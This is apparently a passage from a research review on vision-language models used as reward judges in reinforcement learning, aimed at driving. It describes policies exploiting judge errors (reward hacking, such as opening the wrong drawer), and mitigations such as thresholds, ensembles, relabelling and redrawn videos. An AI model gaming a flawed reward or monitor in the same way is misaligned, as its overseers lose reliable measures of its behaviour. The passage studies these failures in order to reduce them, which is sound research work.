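A threshold blocks small errors by withholding the reward unless the score is high. Huang and colleagues set theirs so that about 90 per cent of correct matches would pass, and gave the reward only once per instruction. This raised the single-frame agent's score in Minigrid from 12.4 to 31.2 but slightly lowered it in Montezuma's Revenge, from 0.142 to 0.137. They then reduced the reward for instructions that CLIP marked as completed too often. That helped in both games but lowered the Crafter score from 10.7 to 7.95, because survival there involves repeating actions such as drinking. Driving also consists largely of repeated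 actions, so a similar rule could penalise a car for constantly keeping its distance.

A confidence threshold cannot remove mistakes that the VLM makes with high confidence. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) instead filters by behaviour, querying the VLM only about attempts that resemble an expert's movements. This avoids rewarding bizarre behaviour, but the VLM still has to judge attempts that look almost right, which is where Robometer failed.

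Ensembles, which combine several judges, reduce errors that the judges don't share. If four judges make independent errors and we average their scores, the highest-scoring of 1,000 behaviours has a true value of 2.9, compared with 2.3 for a single judge. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the value is only 2.4. An ensemble of CLIP models may be closer to the second case, because most of them handle negation badly and could all misread "no car accidents". None of the driving systems described above trains with an ensemble of judges, so the benefit for driving is unknown.

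Disagreement between a judge's scores can also be a sign that the reward is unreliable. The title of *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) refers to judges that score the same robot movement differently when someone rewords the instruction. A training program could score each image against several wordings and reduce the reward when the scores conflict. This would catch errors that depend on the wording, but not those caused by an object that the VLM cannot see under any wording.

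Fresh labels on the policy's own behaviour block exploits that the policy has already found. Fu and colleagues left the VLM unchanged and trained two small networks to adjust its image and text vectors, so that images from successful attempts scored higher than those from failures. This accounts for the rise from 54 to 76 per cent in their table. The gain was smaller, from 57 to 65 per cent, when the goal's position varied between attempts. The simulator's success signal provided the labels. On real roads, people would have to label at least the behaviour that no sensor can classify.

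Labels also become outdated as the policy changes. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) investigates how learning changes the situations a success monitor must judge, and its title suggests that as a policy stops making obvious mistakes, those that remain may be harder to recognise. Researchers would need to collect labels repeatedly, and small samples can miss rare errors. If people check 200 images and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent.

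Labels from expert demonstrations take less work to collect but cover a narrower range of behaviour. Gumbsch and colleagues had a VLM rewrite its own instructions until they worked well on three demonstrations. On a task where a robot moves a can, the share of unfinished attempts that the VLM accepted as complete fell from 26.1 per cent to 0, but the share of real successes it recognised also fell, from 100 to 68.8 per cent. These figures come from the same demonstrations that guided the rewriting, so they are weak evidence of how the VLM would judge strange behaviour that a policy might discover later. Policies trained with the new instructions nevertheless succeeded more often, including on a real robot.

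Luo and colleagues made the most targeted fix. They redrew each video with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original position, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Training on Robometer's scores for the redrawn videos raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points. The fix works because the researchers knew which visible change was misleading. A driving simulator could redraw a scene just as easily, but someone would first have to identify what the VLM was wrongly rewarding.

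### If the VLM is not in the car

These systems use the VLM only in training. The finished policy drives without it, so a slow or mistaken answer from the VLM cannot interrupt a manoeuvre, as it could in a system that queries a VLM while driving.

The policy learns from the VLM's mistakes. If CLIP's errors set the target speed to zero in most scenes of one kind, the policy learns to stop in those scenes and will still stop there after the researchers remove CLIP.

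The drawer experiment shows this on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues trained their policies in simulation and then ran them on a real arm without further training, so Robometer had no part in controlling the arm. The policy trained only on demonstrations opened the wrong drawer and failed in 8.3 per cent of 120 trials. This rate rose to 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer's scores and to 10.0 per cent after training on the simulator's record.

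Replacing Robometer with a better judge at that point would not have changed which drawer the robot opened. Similarly, correcting an error in a driving reward does not change how the agent drives until developers retrain the policy.
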